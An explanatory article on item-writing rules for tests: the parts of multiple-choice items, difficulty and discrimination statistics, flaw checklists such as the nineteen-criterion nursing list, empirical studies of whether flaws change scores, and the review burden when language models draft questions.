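# Item-Writing Guidelines for Tests, and How AI-Generated Questions Are Checked Against Them

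## What a test item is, and how a badly written one distorts a score

Item-writing guidelines are rules for writing test questions. Testing companies, schools and professional boards give them to the people who write and review questions. Some rules concern the mechanics of a question, such as how to phrase the wrong answers so that they do not give away the right one. Others concern content that would put some test takers at an unfair disadvantage. Test developers now also use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to draft questions, and they check the drafts against the same rules.

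People who build tests call a question an *item*. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) applies the word to any statement, question, exercise or task to which a test taker selects or constructs a response. An item includes everything the test taker sees, together with the rule for scoring the answer.

### The parts of an item

A multiple-choice item has a *stem*, which poses the question, and a set of options. The correct option is the *key*, and each wrong one is a *distractor*. In an example from *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning* (Haladyna, 2022), the stem is a question about which type of travel from Ankara to Istanbul is most economical, and the options are bus, train and plane. Bus is the key. Train and plane are meant to attract test takers who do not know the answer.

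In a constructed-response item the test taker produces the answer, which may range from a single number to an essay or a mathematical proof. Haladyna gives the example of a question about roughly how many hours the train from Ankara to Istanbul takes. Because the item lists no options, the scoring rule has to cover more possible answers. If the timetable shows four and a half hours, somebody must decide beforehand whether "four" earns the point. The *scoring guide* records such decisions, and for an essay it may have to describe, with examples, what separates each score from the next.

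### What a score should reflect

The *construct* is the knowledge, skill or ability that the developers want the test to measure, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension in French. A pupil who can divide fractions may still fail an arithmetic item because they don't know the word "gazebo" in its story. Differences in scores that come from something other than the construct are called *construct-irrelevant variance*, and most item-writing rules exist to reduce it.

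Whether a source of difficulty is irrelevant depends on how the developers define the construct. A long story around a sum adds irrelevant difficulty to a test of arithmetic, but reading it may be part of the skill measured by a test of applying arithmetic to written problems. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, argue that developers can discuss relevant and irrelevant variance precisely only once they have defined the target of measurement unambiguously, and that such precision is typically absent. A reviewer with a vague construct definition can still spot a grammatical slip, but has no good way to decide whether the vocabulary is too hard.

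*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support what somebody concludes from test scores. Haladyna rejects the phrase "valid test" because validity is a property of the conclusion, not the test. An arithmetic score might support the conclusion that a pupil is ready for algebra but not a judgement about the pupil's teacher. Each use of a score needs its own evidence, including evidence that the items are sound. Rodriguez, in *Selected Response Item Development*, calls items the building blocks of standardised tests.

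### Difficulty and discrimination

After people have answered an item, analysts usually compute its difficulty and discrimination. *Difficulty* is the proportion who answered correctly, so an item with a difficulty of 0.90 is easy. *Discrimination* is the correlation between success on the item and the total test score. If it is clearly positive, people who got the item right also tended to do well overall. If it is near zero, the item doesn't separate stronger from weaker test takers. If it is negative, stronger test takers missed the item more often than weaker ones, and a good first step is to check the answer key for a mistake.

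Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, describe the standard way of catching poor items, which is to look for a difficulty that is too high or too low, or a weak correlation with the total score. They stress that both numbers depend on who took the test. The same item looks easier in a strong class than in a weak one, and its correlation with the total score is usually higher in a group of mixed ability than among people of similar ability.

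Item response theory, a family of statistical models that came into wide use from the 1970s, deals with this by putting people and items on one scale. In the two-parameter model, the probability P that a person answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the person's ability, usually on a scale with zero as the average of some population. The parameter b is the item's difficulty. When θ equals b the exponent is zero and P is one half, so b marks the ability at which a person has an even chance. A larger b makes the item harder for everyone. The parameter a is the discrimination, and it sets how steeply the probability climbs around b. Take two items with b = 0. If a is 2, a person at θ = −1 succeeds 12% of the time and a person at θ = +1 succeeds 88% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, and a right answer is much weaker evidence about who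 is who.

When the model fits the data, a and b stay the same whichever group supplies the responses, but estimating them requires a larger sample. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, says the two-parameter model needs at least about 250 responses per item and that many experts would want more. Hambleton and Jones recommend over 500 for item response models in general.

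The formula has no term for guessing, so P falls towards zero for a person of very low ability, even though random guessing on a four-option item succeeds a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version adds a floor to the curve to account for guessing. Fitting it requires still more data, and according to Livingston its results tend to be very similar to those of the two-parameter model.

### How a careless item changes the numbers

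Suppose 100 people answer an item with four options. Forty know the answer and choose it. The other sixty guess, and a quarter of them, fifteen people, choose the right answer by luck. Fifty-five people answer correctly, so the item's difficulty is 0.55.

Now suppose the stem ends with "an" and two of the distractors begin with a consonant. Anyone who notices can rule those two out. If all sixty guessers notice, they choose between two options and thirty of them succeed. Seventy people now answer correctly, though nobody knows more than before.

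The item has become easier, but it is also worse evidence of who knows the answer. In the clean version, 15 of the 55 correct answers were lucky guesses (27%), and in the careless version 30 of the 70 are (43%). The correlation between knowing the answer and giving it drops from 0.74 to 0.53. An analyst may still see nothing wrong, because a difficulty of 0.70 is unremarkable and the loss of discrimination is hard to notice without a clean version for comparison. A person checking the item against a list of common mistakes can find the stray "an" in seconds, before anyone takes the test.

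Wording can also make an item look harder than it is. If ten of the forty people who know the answer misread an ambiguous stem and choose a distractor, 45 people answer correctly instead of 55. We can't tell from that number alone whether the difficulty comes from the subject matter or the wording.

Clues in badly written items distort scores more systematically than random guessing does, because they help the same alert people on item after item. Haladyna thinks guessing is an overrated threat, since random guessing on a test with three options per item earns 33% on average, and a person would have to be extremely lucky to score much higher than deserved. That is a fair point about blind guessing, but it doesn't cover guessing helped by clues. Suppose a test has forty four-option items, each with a careless flaw that lets an alert person rule out two wrong options, and two people each know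 sixteen of the answers. One notices the clues and guesses between two options on the remaining twenty-four items, for an expected score of 28. The other misses them and guesses among four, for an expected score of 22, which luck will typically move by about two points in either direction. The six-point gap between their expected scores is construct-irrelevant variance, unless the test is meant to measure test-taking skill.

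A reviewer who finds the "an" has shown that the item breaks a rule. Showing that a rewrite improved the item requires new responses, with fewer lucky correct answers and higher discrimination. Even then, fixing one of the forty items will rarely show that the test as a whole measures better, because it lowers the alert guesser's expected score by at most a quarter of a point.

### The path of an item

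Most large testing programmes take an item through roughly the same stages. Educational Testing Service, the US organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE, lists them in its corporate standards as requirements for its staff (ETS, 2014).

| Stage | What happens | Where written guidelines enter |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developers define the construct, the item formats, the length of the test and the statistical targets | The choice of formats settles which rules apply |
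| Drafting | Writers compose items to fit the specification | Writers follow the item-writing rules |
| Content review | Subject experts check accuracy, language, fit to the specification and the scoring guide | Reviewers use the same rules as a checklist |
| Fairness review | Trained reviewers look for content that could disadvantage or upset a group | Fairness guidelines tell them what to look for |
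| Pilot | A sample of test takers answers the items | No direct role |
| Statistical analysis | Analysts compute difficulty, discrimination and differences between groups of equal ability | The rules can help to explain a bad number |
| Operational use | The items count towards real scores | Periodic reviews check old items against current guidelines |

According to ETS, "pretest" and "field test" generally mean the same thing, while a "pilot test" uses a small sample. Many programmes collect pretest data through what Livingston calls embedded pretesting. They place new items in a live test, leave them out of the scoring, and do not tell test takers which ones they are. ETS also considers it good practice to pretest an item again after a substantial revision, because the old statistics describe the earlier version.

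ETS does not want its standards applied literally where a consensus of sound professional judgement finds that inappropriate. Item-writing rules need similar flexibility, which will matter once software checks items against them.

When separate teams handle different stages of test development, an item writer may never learn that last year's items discriminated poorly, or why. Huff and colleagues describe a historical divide of this kind between the teams that write items and the teams that analyse the responses, with separate specifications for content and for statistics.

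Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, examined 52,759 English and mathematics items from US state tests for grades 3 to 11, excluding those still waiting for a field test. Developers had permanently rejected 34% of them. They rejected 14% of all the items before field testing and another 20% after the items had reached students. The recorded reasons include faulty content, poor statistics, bias and scoring problems, along with some unrelated to the item itself. It is hard to say how common each reason was, because only 19% of the rejected items in the data set aside for testing Maeda and Lu's software had a usable explanation.

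### Why cheap drafting makes review the bottleneck

When people wrote every item, slow drafting limited the work in the later stages. Language models remove that limit. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 items in an afternoon. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs about 167 hours to read them once. At 250 responses per item, the pilot needs 250,000 responses, or 50,000 test takers if each answers five new items.

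Faster drafting does not reduce the work of checking items. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026), a paper on mapping test items to the skills they require, notes that when experts edit what a model generates, their workload grows in direct proportion to the amount of material. Better instructions to the model help somewhat. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2025) advises developers to include item-writing guidance in the prompt, such as an instruction to avoid double negatives. AIR's own extensive prompt still produced redundant items, which people found by reading them, and AIR then piloted the items with about 700 people.

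Software can thin out a pile of generated items before experts review it, but the experts then see only the items the software keeps. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, tested the effect of this filtering on 32,000 generated items for personality questionnaires. The study used several programs that turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Brooks assembled 40-item forms for expert review from the same pool, changing only the program. The forms had a median of 6 items in common, although every complete form covered all the intended content. The study was a simulation without respondents, so it cannot show which form would have measured personality best.

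## The rules for multiple-choice items

Most rules that reviewers apply to multiple-choice items come from textbooks. Haladyna and Downing (1989), in *A Taxonomy of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, analysed 46 textbooks and other sources on educational measurement and sorted the advice into 43 rules. They had little research to draw on. According to *Advances in Item Design*, a short article that cites their work, people learned to write items mostly from personal experience or a mentor.

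Thirteen years later, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez revised the list in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (2002). They reviewed 27 textbooks, along with 27 research studies and reviews published since 1990, and arrived at 31 guidelines. They intended these mainly for classroom tests but thought developers of large-scale tests might use them too.

### Validity by consensus

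Haladyna and Downing supported each rule with "validity by consensus", their term for treating agreement among the sources' recommendations as evidence for the rule. "Validity" here means how well supported a rule is, not what someone may conclude from a test score.

The experts disagreed about negative stems (those with a "not" or "except" in them) and "none of the above." Some accept an occasional negative stem if the wording is simple, while others think such items are hard to write well and confusing when mixed with positive ones, according to FutureLearn's *Framework of item flaws and their potential effect*. A few textbooks recommend "none of the above" as a way to make items harder. Haladyna and colleagues seem to have dealt with both disagreements by softening the rules. The 2002 list lets writers use "none of the above" carefully, and negative words cautiously if they print them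 in bold capitals.

Frey, Petersen and colleagues (2005), in *Item-writing rules*, applied a similar method to twenty textbooks, only five of which Haladyna and colleagues had used. They found forty rules that appeared in at least two of the books. The 2002 review also supported nineteen of these rules, including the twelve that the textbooks recommended most often. Part of the mismatch arises because Frey and colleagues included rules for matching and fill-in-the-blank items.

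That is good evidence that the experts agree, but weaker evidence that they are right. Textbook authors read one another, so a rule that appears in twenty books may have come from just one of them. The advice on the number of options, for example, has changed. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, a reprint of the 1989 list, includes the rule to use as many options as feasible. By 2002, research had persuaded Haladyna and colleagues that three were adequate.

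Frey and colleagues quote an earlier review's claim that some rules "make sense regardless of the outcome of empirical studies". This seems right for the rule that an item should have exactly one correct option, but less obviously right for the rule that options should be listed vertically.

### What the 31 guidelines cover

The 2002 list has five groups: eight guidelines on content, two on format, three on style, four on the stem and fourteen on the options. These groups do not separate substance from layout. Substance includes whether an item asks about something important, whether its key is correct and whether its distractors match mistakes that people really make. Layout includes the order of the options. A reviewer who simply counts broken rules gives a wrong key the same weight as options in an odd order, although a wrong key makes an item worthless and an odd order probably slows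 most people by a second or two.

**Content.** Each item should test one specific piece of content and one kind of thinking, because a wrong answer to a two-part item doesn't show which part the person missed. The content should be important, and neither too specific nor too general. To test understanding, the writer should use new examples and paraphrase the textbook, since a pupil can recognise a familiar sentence without understanding it. Items should be independent, because otherwise the stem of one may give away the key of the next. The vocabulary should suit the people taking the test.

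The remaining two content guidelines are to avoid opinions and trick questions. A question about which country has the best kebabs has no defensible correct answer. Haladyna's example of a trick question is where Panama hats originate, which tempts people to choose Panama if it is among the options. Haladyna gives the correct answer as Chile, but Panama hats come from Ecuador. Checking the question against rules about wording would not have revealed this error.

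**Format and style.** The main format to avoid is the complex multiple-choice item, also known as Type K, which lists several numbered statements and offers combinations of them as options. If the options are "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 3" and "1, 2 and 3", a person who knows only that statement 1 is false can rule out everything except "2 and 3" and earn full credit for knowing a third of the content. The other format guideline is to list options vertically.

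Under the style guidelines, item writers should proofread, use correct grammar and minimize how much test-takers have to read. Haladyna recalls a licensing test for police officers in which the stems were very long and much of their content was irrelevant, and attributes the candidates' very low scores to those stems.

**The stem.** The stem should contain the central idea and clear directions, without padding. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) gives a useful check, in which the writer covers the options and tries to answer from the stem alone. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails because the options concern heredity, pain, treatment and the sex of the patients, so the test taker has to compare unrelated facts.

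The stem should also be worded positively. A negative stem can make an item too hard, because people may overlook an "except" even in bold capitals, as NBME warns. It can also make an item too easy. *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues, 2006), a study of nursing examinations in Hong Kong, notes that writers often make the one false statement obviously false to avoid ambiguity.

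Exactly one option should be right. NBME adds that the distractors need not be completely wrong. For example, a question about the most likely diagnosis can list several possible diseases, as long as experts agree on which is most likely. All the options must be the same kind of answer so that experts can rank them from worst to best.

Options should not overlap. In an NBME example, the options for a probability include "greater than 50%", "75%" and "90%". If either 75% or 90% were right, "greater than 50%" would be right too, so an alert test-taker can rule out both.

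Two of the layout rules can conflict. Options should appear in logical or numerical order, and the key should appear about equally often in each position across the test. If the options are numbers, their order fixes the position of the key, but the writer can move it by choosing distractors that are all larger or all smaller.

Haladyna and colleagues advise against using "all of the above" at all. Tarrant and colleagues explain that a person who knows that two of the options are right can choose it without knowing about the third, and a person who knows that one is wrong can rule it out. Somebody who correctly chooses "none of the above" has shown only that they can recognise wrong answers.

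Good distractors reflect students' typical errors. *Distractor functioning in modified items* (Rodriguez, 2014) suggests that item writers think of them as "attractors", because they should attract people who hold a particular misconception. A distractor that nobody chooses only gives test-takers more to read.

The longest guideline on the 2002 list is to avoid six kinds of clue to the correct answer. These clues help *testwise* people, who are skilled at getting answers from the form of a test. Most of the examples in this table come from NBME and Haladyna.

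| Clue | Example | What a testwise person infers |
|---|---|---|
| Specific determiners ("always", "never", "completely", "absolutely") | An option stating that memory loss in dementia "is never severe" | Sweeping statements are usually false |
| Clang associations (an option that echoes a word in the stem) | "Unreal" in the stem and "derealization" among the options | The echo marks the key |
| Grammatical inconsistencies | A stem that ends in "are", with only one plural option | Only the plural option fits |
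| A conspicuous correct choice | One option much longer and more detailed than the rest | The writer took most care over the true statement |
| Pairs or triplets of options | "An increase", "a decrease" and "no change" in urine potassium, beside two options on other subjects | One of the three must be right |
| Absurd options | "Good luck" as the most important factor in growing avocados | One fewer option to consider |

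### One item, rewritten

Suppose a science teacher wants to find out whether pupils know why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and writes this item:

Hikers often carry a small stove so that they can enjoy a hot drink at the summit. On a high mountain, water does not boil at the same temperature as at sea level because the air:

- A. never gets warm
- B. exerts less pressure on the water, so that the water boils at a lower temperature
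- C. oxygen
- D. is full of eagles
- E. All of the above

A pupil who has never studied physics can answer this item. The word "never" makes A suspicious, C does not finish the sentence, and D is silly. E is wrong if any of the other options is wrong. That leaves B, which is also the longest option and repeats three words from the stem.

The teacher can repair the item in six steps.

1. Cut the first sentence. It is window dressing, since nobody needs the hikers to answer.
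2. Turn the rest of the stem into a positive question: "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level?" The stem now reveals which way the temperature changes, but the old key revealed that as well, and the teacher wants to test the reason.
3. Shorten the key to "The air exerts less pressure." It no longer stands out by its length or repeats the stem.
4. Repair the distractors that contain a believable mistake. A pupil might well think that cold air is the cause, so "never gets warm" becomes "The air holds less heat." The stray word "oxygen" becomes "The air contains less oxygen." Both statements are true of mountain air, but neither explains the boiling.
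5. Delete the eagles and "all of the above". The latter would now do real damage, because a careful pupil could see that all three remaining statements are true and choose it.
6. Put the options in a consistent order, here alphabetical by the last word.

The result is:

Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level?

- A. The air holds less heat.
- B. The air contains less oxygen.
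- C. The air exerts less pressure.

Pupils can answer both versions correctly with the same knowledge. A pupil without that knowledge should now answer correctly about a third of the time instead of nearly always, though the teacher would need pupils' answers to confirm this. The teacher should also check that the correct answer isn't last in every item.

Published rewrites often change what the item tests. *The Art and Science of Item Writing* (Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues, 2025) revises an item that asks in which part of a plant cell photosynthesis occurs into one that asks how a herbicide that disrupts chloroplasts will affect the plant. The new item may well be better, but a pupil could get the original right and the new one wrong.

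In another of their examples, the revised stem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks which of four statements is correct. Each statement makes one claim about whether the triangle has a right angle and another about its area. The revision removes the original's clumsy grammar, but the item still tests two things at once, and nobody could answer it without seeing the options.

### Later versions of the rules

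*Developing and validating test items* (Haladyna and Rodriguez, 2013) covers the rules for both multiple-choice and constructed-response items. It grew out of Haladyna's 2004 book, which covered only multiple-choice items.

Haladyna's 2022 article, a short restatement for teachers, is stricter than the 2002 list in places. Haladyna now tells teachers to avoid "none of the above" altogether and never to use the complex format. But the article also recommends turning a two-option item into a four-option one by adding "Both A and B" and "Neither A nor B". With only two other options, these amount to "all of the above" and "none of the above". NBME once used items of this type but has since retired them.

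NBME's advice, which deals with medical examinations, is more useful to a reviewer than the 2002 list in how it is organised, because it sorts flaws by their effect on the test taker. Some flaws add irrelevant difficulty: long or unparallel options, complicated stems, inconsistent numbers, vague terms such as "often", negative stems and "none of the above". Others give clues to testwise test takers. The first kind makes an item harder and the second makes it easier, so an item with one of each may have ordinary statistics.

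NBME also disagrees with Haladyna on some substantive points. It calls for three to seven distractors, whereas Haladyna thinks writing a fourth or fifth option is usually a waste of time. It also defends long stems when the aim is to test whether a student can pick out what matters in a patient's history. Sifting the information is then part of what the item is meant to measure, so a reviewer who cuts the "window dressing" would make the item worse.

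Moreno, Martínez and Muñiz (2005), in *New guidelines for developing multiple-choice items*, complained that existing sets of guidelines had overlaps, imprecise language and too many rules. They put the 2002 total at 36, which is the number you get by counting the six clues separately. They wrote a set of twelve guidelines and asked measurement experts and university teachers to rate it.

The 51 teachers who replied liked the short set better than the 29 experts did. The experts gave their lowest rating, 3.22 out of 5, to its completeness. Some objected that four or more options can also be appropriate, and that "none of the above" may be useful and clear. Only 18% of the experts approached sent in an assessment, so their views may not represent the field, but they show that specialists still disputed rules that most textbooks repeat. *Guidelines based on validity criteria for the development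 of multiple choice items* (Moreno, 2015) presents a later set of guidelines, with 24 questions for checking whether a test follows them.

### From advice to a checklist

Advice to writers can be loose, because a writer who reads "keep the length of choices about equal" knows roughly what to do. But a reviewer counting the flawed items among 2,770 needs a criterion that each item either meets or fails.

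Tarrant and colleagues faced this problem with the examinations of one nursing department. They tested 32 common guidelines, taken from the work of Haladyna and colleagues and from two other textbooks, on a random sample of 250 items. They found 19 of the corresponding flaws in the sample, made those their checklist, and dropped the other 13.

Four reviewers then applied it to all 2,770 items. They rated the first 700 separately, then discussed them to agree on what each criterion meant. They disagreed about 310 (15%) of the remaining 2,070 and settled those in further meetings. They found at least one flaw in 46% of all the items.

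| Flaw | What the reviewer looks for | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Language that could mislead a person who knows the answer | 7.5% |
| Negative stem | "Not", "except" or "incorrect" in the stem | 6.9% |
| Implausible distractor | An option that people can dismiss without knowing the material | 6.6% |
| Gratuitous information | Details that nobody needs in order to answer | 6.1% |
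| Wrong number of keys | More than one correct option, or none | 5.6% |
| Longest option correct | A key with more length, detail or complexity than the distractors | 4.8% |
| Logical cue | Only one or two options of the kind that the stem asks for | 4.6% |
| Word repeat | The same word in the stem and the key | 4.0% |
| Unfocused stem | No clear question or problem | 3.1% |
| True-false series | Options that are separate statements to judge one by one | 2.8% |
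| "All of the above" | The phrase as the last option | 1.8% |
| Vague term | "Usually", "often" and the like in an option | 1.7% |
| Absolute term | "Always", "never" and the like in an option | 1.7% |
| "None of the above" | The phrase as the last option | 1.0% |
| Lost sequence | Numbers or dates out of order | 0.9% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | A missing word in the middle of a sentence | 0.5% |
| Complex format | Combinations of numbered statements (Type K) | 0.3% |
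| Grammatical cue | A distractor that does not fit the stem | 0.3% |
| Convergence | A key made of the elements that recur most across the options | 0.2% |

In one of NBME's examples of convergence, the key is that local anaesthetics work best in the "cationic form, acting from inside the nerve membrane". The distractors vary the form, the side of the membrane or both. A test-taker who knows no pharmacology can still find the key by counting, because "inside" appears more often than "outside", "anionic" appears only once, and more options name a charged form than an uncharged one. Convergence happens when the writer starts with the key and makes each distractor by changing part of it.

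The checklist draws on more than the 2002 list. Its criterion about blanks matches a rule on the 1989 list that Haladyna and colleagues later dropped. A rule about vague terms appears in Frey and colleagues' collection and in NBME's guide, but not on the 1989 or 2002 list.

Turning advice into yes-or-no criteria removed most of the qualifications. Haladyna and colleagues allow a cautious negative in the stem if it is in bold capitals, and they allow "none of the above" if it is used with care. On the checklist, both are always flaws. Other criteria still call for judgement. One option in any set is likely to be slightly longer than the rest, and in a four-option item it will be the key about a quarter of the time by chance. The checklist gives no figure for how much longer the key can be before it counts as a flaw, so somebody has to decide. A person or a program can find "all of the above"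 by looking for the words, but deciding whether a distractor is plausible takes knowledge of the subject and of the students.

The checklist also leaves out much of what Haladyna and colleagues say about the content of items, and has no criterion for triviality. An item that asks nursing students what year Florence Nightingale was born, with the options 1810, 1820 and 1830, passes all nineteen criteria. Tarrant and colleagues do not name the thirteen guidelines they dropped, so we can't tell whether they looked for trivial items and found none, or never had triviality on their list. They did separately rate the level of thinking each item required, and found that 91% of the items tested only recall or basic comprehension.

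The checklist has no criteria for opinions, tricks or phrases copied from the textbook either. Some of the missing rules would be hard to apply to an item on its own. A reviewer would need the other items to tell whether it gives away one of their answers, and the course materials to tell whether its wording is new to the students.

The nineteen criteria reflect the habits of one group of teachers, so it is not surprising that other researchers have changed them or started from another source. The questionnaire in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of a Spanish examination for doctors, follows NBME's guide and therefore includes a criterion that the nineteen lack, for sets in which some of the options cover every possibility. (*The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, the source of the nineteen, is easy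 to mistake for two papers, because an advance copy carries the name of the journal *Nurse Education Today* while the PubMed entry gives *Nurse Education in Practice*.)

Researchers also define individual flaws differently. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* classifies a stem that the options complete as "awkward stem structure". Haladyna and colleagues accept such stems, as did the 1989 list. A reviewer could therefore correctly flag an item under one list and pass it under another.

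The choice of list can affect the percentage of items found to be flawed. *Flaws of multiple choice questions in teacher-constructed nursing examinations*, a study at three Middle Eastern universities, used 22 principles and found flaws in 90 of 98 items, or 92%. That is twice the rate in Hong Kong. The two percentages alone don't show whether the Middle Eastern teachers wrote worse items, the researchers found more flaws because their list was longer, or both.

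## Evidence on whether the multiple-choice rules matter

Counting flawed items is worthwhile only if the flaws change people's scores. Some researchers test this by writing an item in two versions, one with the flaw and one without, and giving them to comparable groups. Others compare the flawed items in old examinations with the rest. Old examinations are easier to study and supply most of the evidence, but their flawed and unflawed items cover different content, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from the flaw.

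### The number of options

According to Rodriguez, researchers have studied the number of options about three times as much as any other issue in item writing. The main summary is Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 27 published articles, *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*. On average, going from five or four options to three had little or no effect on difficulty, discrimination or *reliability* (the consistency of test scores). Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes the resulting advice to write one correct option and two plausible distractors.

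The likely reason is that most items don't have three or four working distractors, and deleting an option that almost nobody chooses can't change the results much. Ali and Ruit (2015), in *The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level*, looked at medical school items with poor statistics. In the 23 items they left unchanged, only 23 of the 80 distractors had attracted at least 5% of the students.

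Tarrant and Ware removed the least-chosen distractor from 41 four-option nursing items and compared the two versions across two successive classes. Ali and Ruit report that average difficulty and discrimination barely changed. In *More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993), psychology students did significantly better on 144 three-option questions than an earlier class had done on the same questions with four options, even after a correction for guessing. The researchers suggest that the shorter items may have been more valid, but the later class may instead have known more psychology.

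These results apply best to items that people have already answered, because the responses show which distractor to delete. Someone writing a new item with only two distractors has to predict which mistakes students will make.

Rodriguez also points out that more three-option items fit into a testing period, so the test can cover more content. The extra items probably raise reliability only slightly. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, going from 40 items to 44 raises a reliability of 0.70 to about 0.72.

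### Long keys, negative stems and "none of the above"

Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018) tested ten rules directly in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*. They wrote 100 pairs of five-option medical items, ten for each rule. Both items in a pair covered the same content, but only one broke the rule. In a mock examination, 263 medical students in Adelaide each answered one item from every pair. The researchers later dropped two of the negative-stem pairs because of copying errors.

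| Flaw | Correct with the flaw | Correct without it | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess wording | 61% | 57% | Harder | Unclear |
| Longest option correct | 66% | 62% | Easier | Easier |
| A conspicuous pair of options | 50% | 54% | Easier | Unclear |
| "None" or "all of the above" as a distractor | 49% | 52% | Harder | Unclear |
| Negative stem | 61% | 50% | Harder | Easier |
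| Stem without clear directions | 58% | 61% | Harder | Unclear |
| Central idea in the options, not the stem | 51% | 64% | Harder | Harder |
| Options out of order | 47% | 49% | None | Unclear |
| A term named after a person, as a clue | 71% | 63% | Easier | Easier |
| Implausible distractors | 51% | 47% | Easier | Easier |

Pham and colleagues predicted nine effects. Four appeared, four were too small to distinguish from chance, and one was the opposite of what they predicted. The largest effect supports the rule that a stem should contain the central idea. Students scored 13 percentage points lower when questions broke that rule.

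The percentages are better evidence about these particular items than about the rules. The "easier" and "harder" labels come from comparing students' average scores. When the researchers compared the items instead, none of the differences was significant, and the margin of error was about 20 percentage points either way. Ten pairs are too few to separate the effect of a flaw from other differences between the items. The researchers also split the students by surname, and the students knew what the study was about.

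In the flawed versions of the ten items, the longest option was always correct, so a student who noticed this would have answered all ten correctly. The average score rose by only four points, which suggests that few students used the clue, at least in a mock examination with nothing at stake.

**Negative stems.** The evidence conflicts. Tamir (1993), cited by Pham and colleagues, found that negative wording made items harder when they tested higher-order thinking. Pais, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, found flaws in 55.8% of the items on a set of medical examinations. Items with flaws in the stem or the options were harder and discriminated less well, mainly because of negative stems and "none of the above". In Adelaide, however, the negative versions were ten points easier. The researchers attribute this to the habit, described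 earlier, of making the one false statement too obvious.

Even comparing negative and positive versions of the same item cannot isolate the effect of the word "not". A five-option negative item needs four true statements and one false one, while the positive version needs one true statement and four false ones. Rewriting the stem therefore means replacing most of the options, and the new ones may be more or less tempting than the old.

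**"None of the above" and "all of the above".** The effect of these options depends on whether they are the correct answer. Harasym and colleagues (1998) found that students who recognised two correct options chose "all of the above", which raised their scores and made the scores less reliable. Pham and colleagues, who describe that study, used the two phrases only as distractors and found no clear difference. They also cite Rich and Johanson (1990), who found that "none of the above" made items harder and less discriminating. Frary (1991) thought that careful use of "none of the above" was acceptable in items that would otherwise be too easy. This evidence seems to support the cautious wording of the 2002 guideline rather than an outright ban.

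### Who passes and who fails

*The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) is the best-known study of how breaking the rules affects students. It covers four examinations from the first two years of medical school. Three judges, who had not seen how the items performed, compared all 219 items with the 31 guidelines and found 100 items with flaws. Two-thirds of the flawed items had an unfocused stem, a negative stem or both.

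Because teachers had set a passing standard for each item before the examinations, Downing could work out who would have passed on the unflawed items alone and on the flawed items alone.

| Examination | Unflawed / flawed items | Average correct, unflawed / flawed | Students | Passed on unflawed items | Passed on flawed items | Passed the whole examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 / 27 | 75% / 71% | 199 | 187 | 178 | 191 |
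| B | 14 / 26 | 81% / 74% | 179 | 169 | 165 | 171 |
| C | 26 / 28 | 73% / 58% | 177 | 151 | 89 | 133 |
| D | 34 / 19 | 69% / 69% | 194 | 139 | 142 | 142 |
| Total | 119 / 100 | | 749 | 646 | 574 | 637 |

In total, 86% passed on the unflawed items and 77% on the flawed ones. (The 53% and 47% in the abstract are each item type's share of all the passes, not pass rates.) The 749 results include more than one from some students, who sat several of the examinations. In 102 cases the student passed on the unflawed items and failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 cases the reverse happened.

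Downing concluded that flawed items may have wrongly failed as many as 10–15% of the students tested. Pham and colleagues and Ali and Ruit both repeat the figure as a share of the students who failed, which is a different claim. Neither version fits the table well. Only 112 of the 749 students failed the examinations they took, and 103 would have failed if only the unflawed items had counted, a net gain of nine passes. Examination C would have had 18 more passes, and each of the others slightly fewer.

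Examination C also accounts for 62 of the 72 extra passes on the unflawed items. Its flawed items were much harder than its unflawed ones, though the teachers had set almost the same pass mark for both sets (59% and 58%). The flaws may have made the items harder, or the flawed items may have covered harder topics. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody rewrote the flawed items to remove the flaws. Downing acknowledges that chance also affects who passes a set of 14 or 26 items.

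On three of the four examinations, scores on the flawed items were more reliable than scores on the unflawed ones, after adjustment for the number of items. Downing explains that only random error lowers reliability. If the same students answer wrongly whenever a stem is unfocused, the error is consistent and reliability does not fall.

Downing estimated this consistent error by correlating the students' scores on the two sets of items and correcting for unreliability. If both sets measured the same thing, the result should be close to 1. It was 0.77 on examination C, and since 1 − 0.77² = 0.41, Downing attributes up to 41% of the variation in scores to the flaws. The median for the four examinations was 20%. These figures are probably too high, because two sets of items on different topics would not correlate perfectly even if every item were well written.

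Measurement Research Associates reports a larger gap in a simulation based on real examination data. On the flawed items, which had negative stems or asked for several true-or-false judgements, 37% of candidates passed, compared with 71% on the unflawed items. But the simulation used a pass mark of 65% for both sets, so it would have shown a gap if the flawed items were harder, even if the flaws weren't what made them harder.

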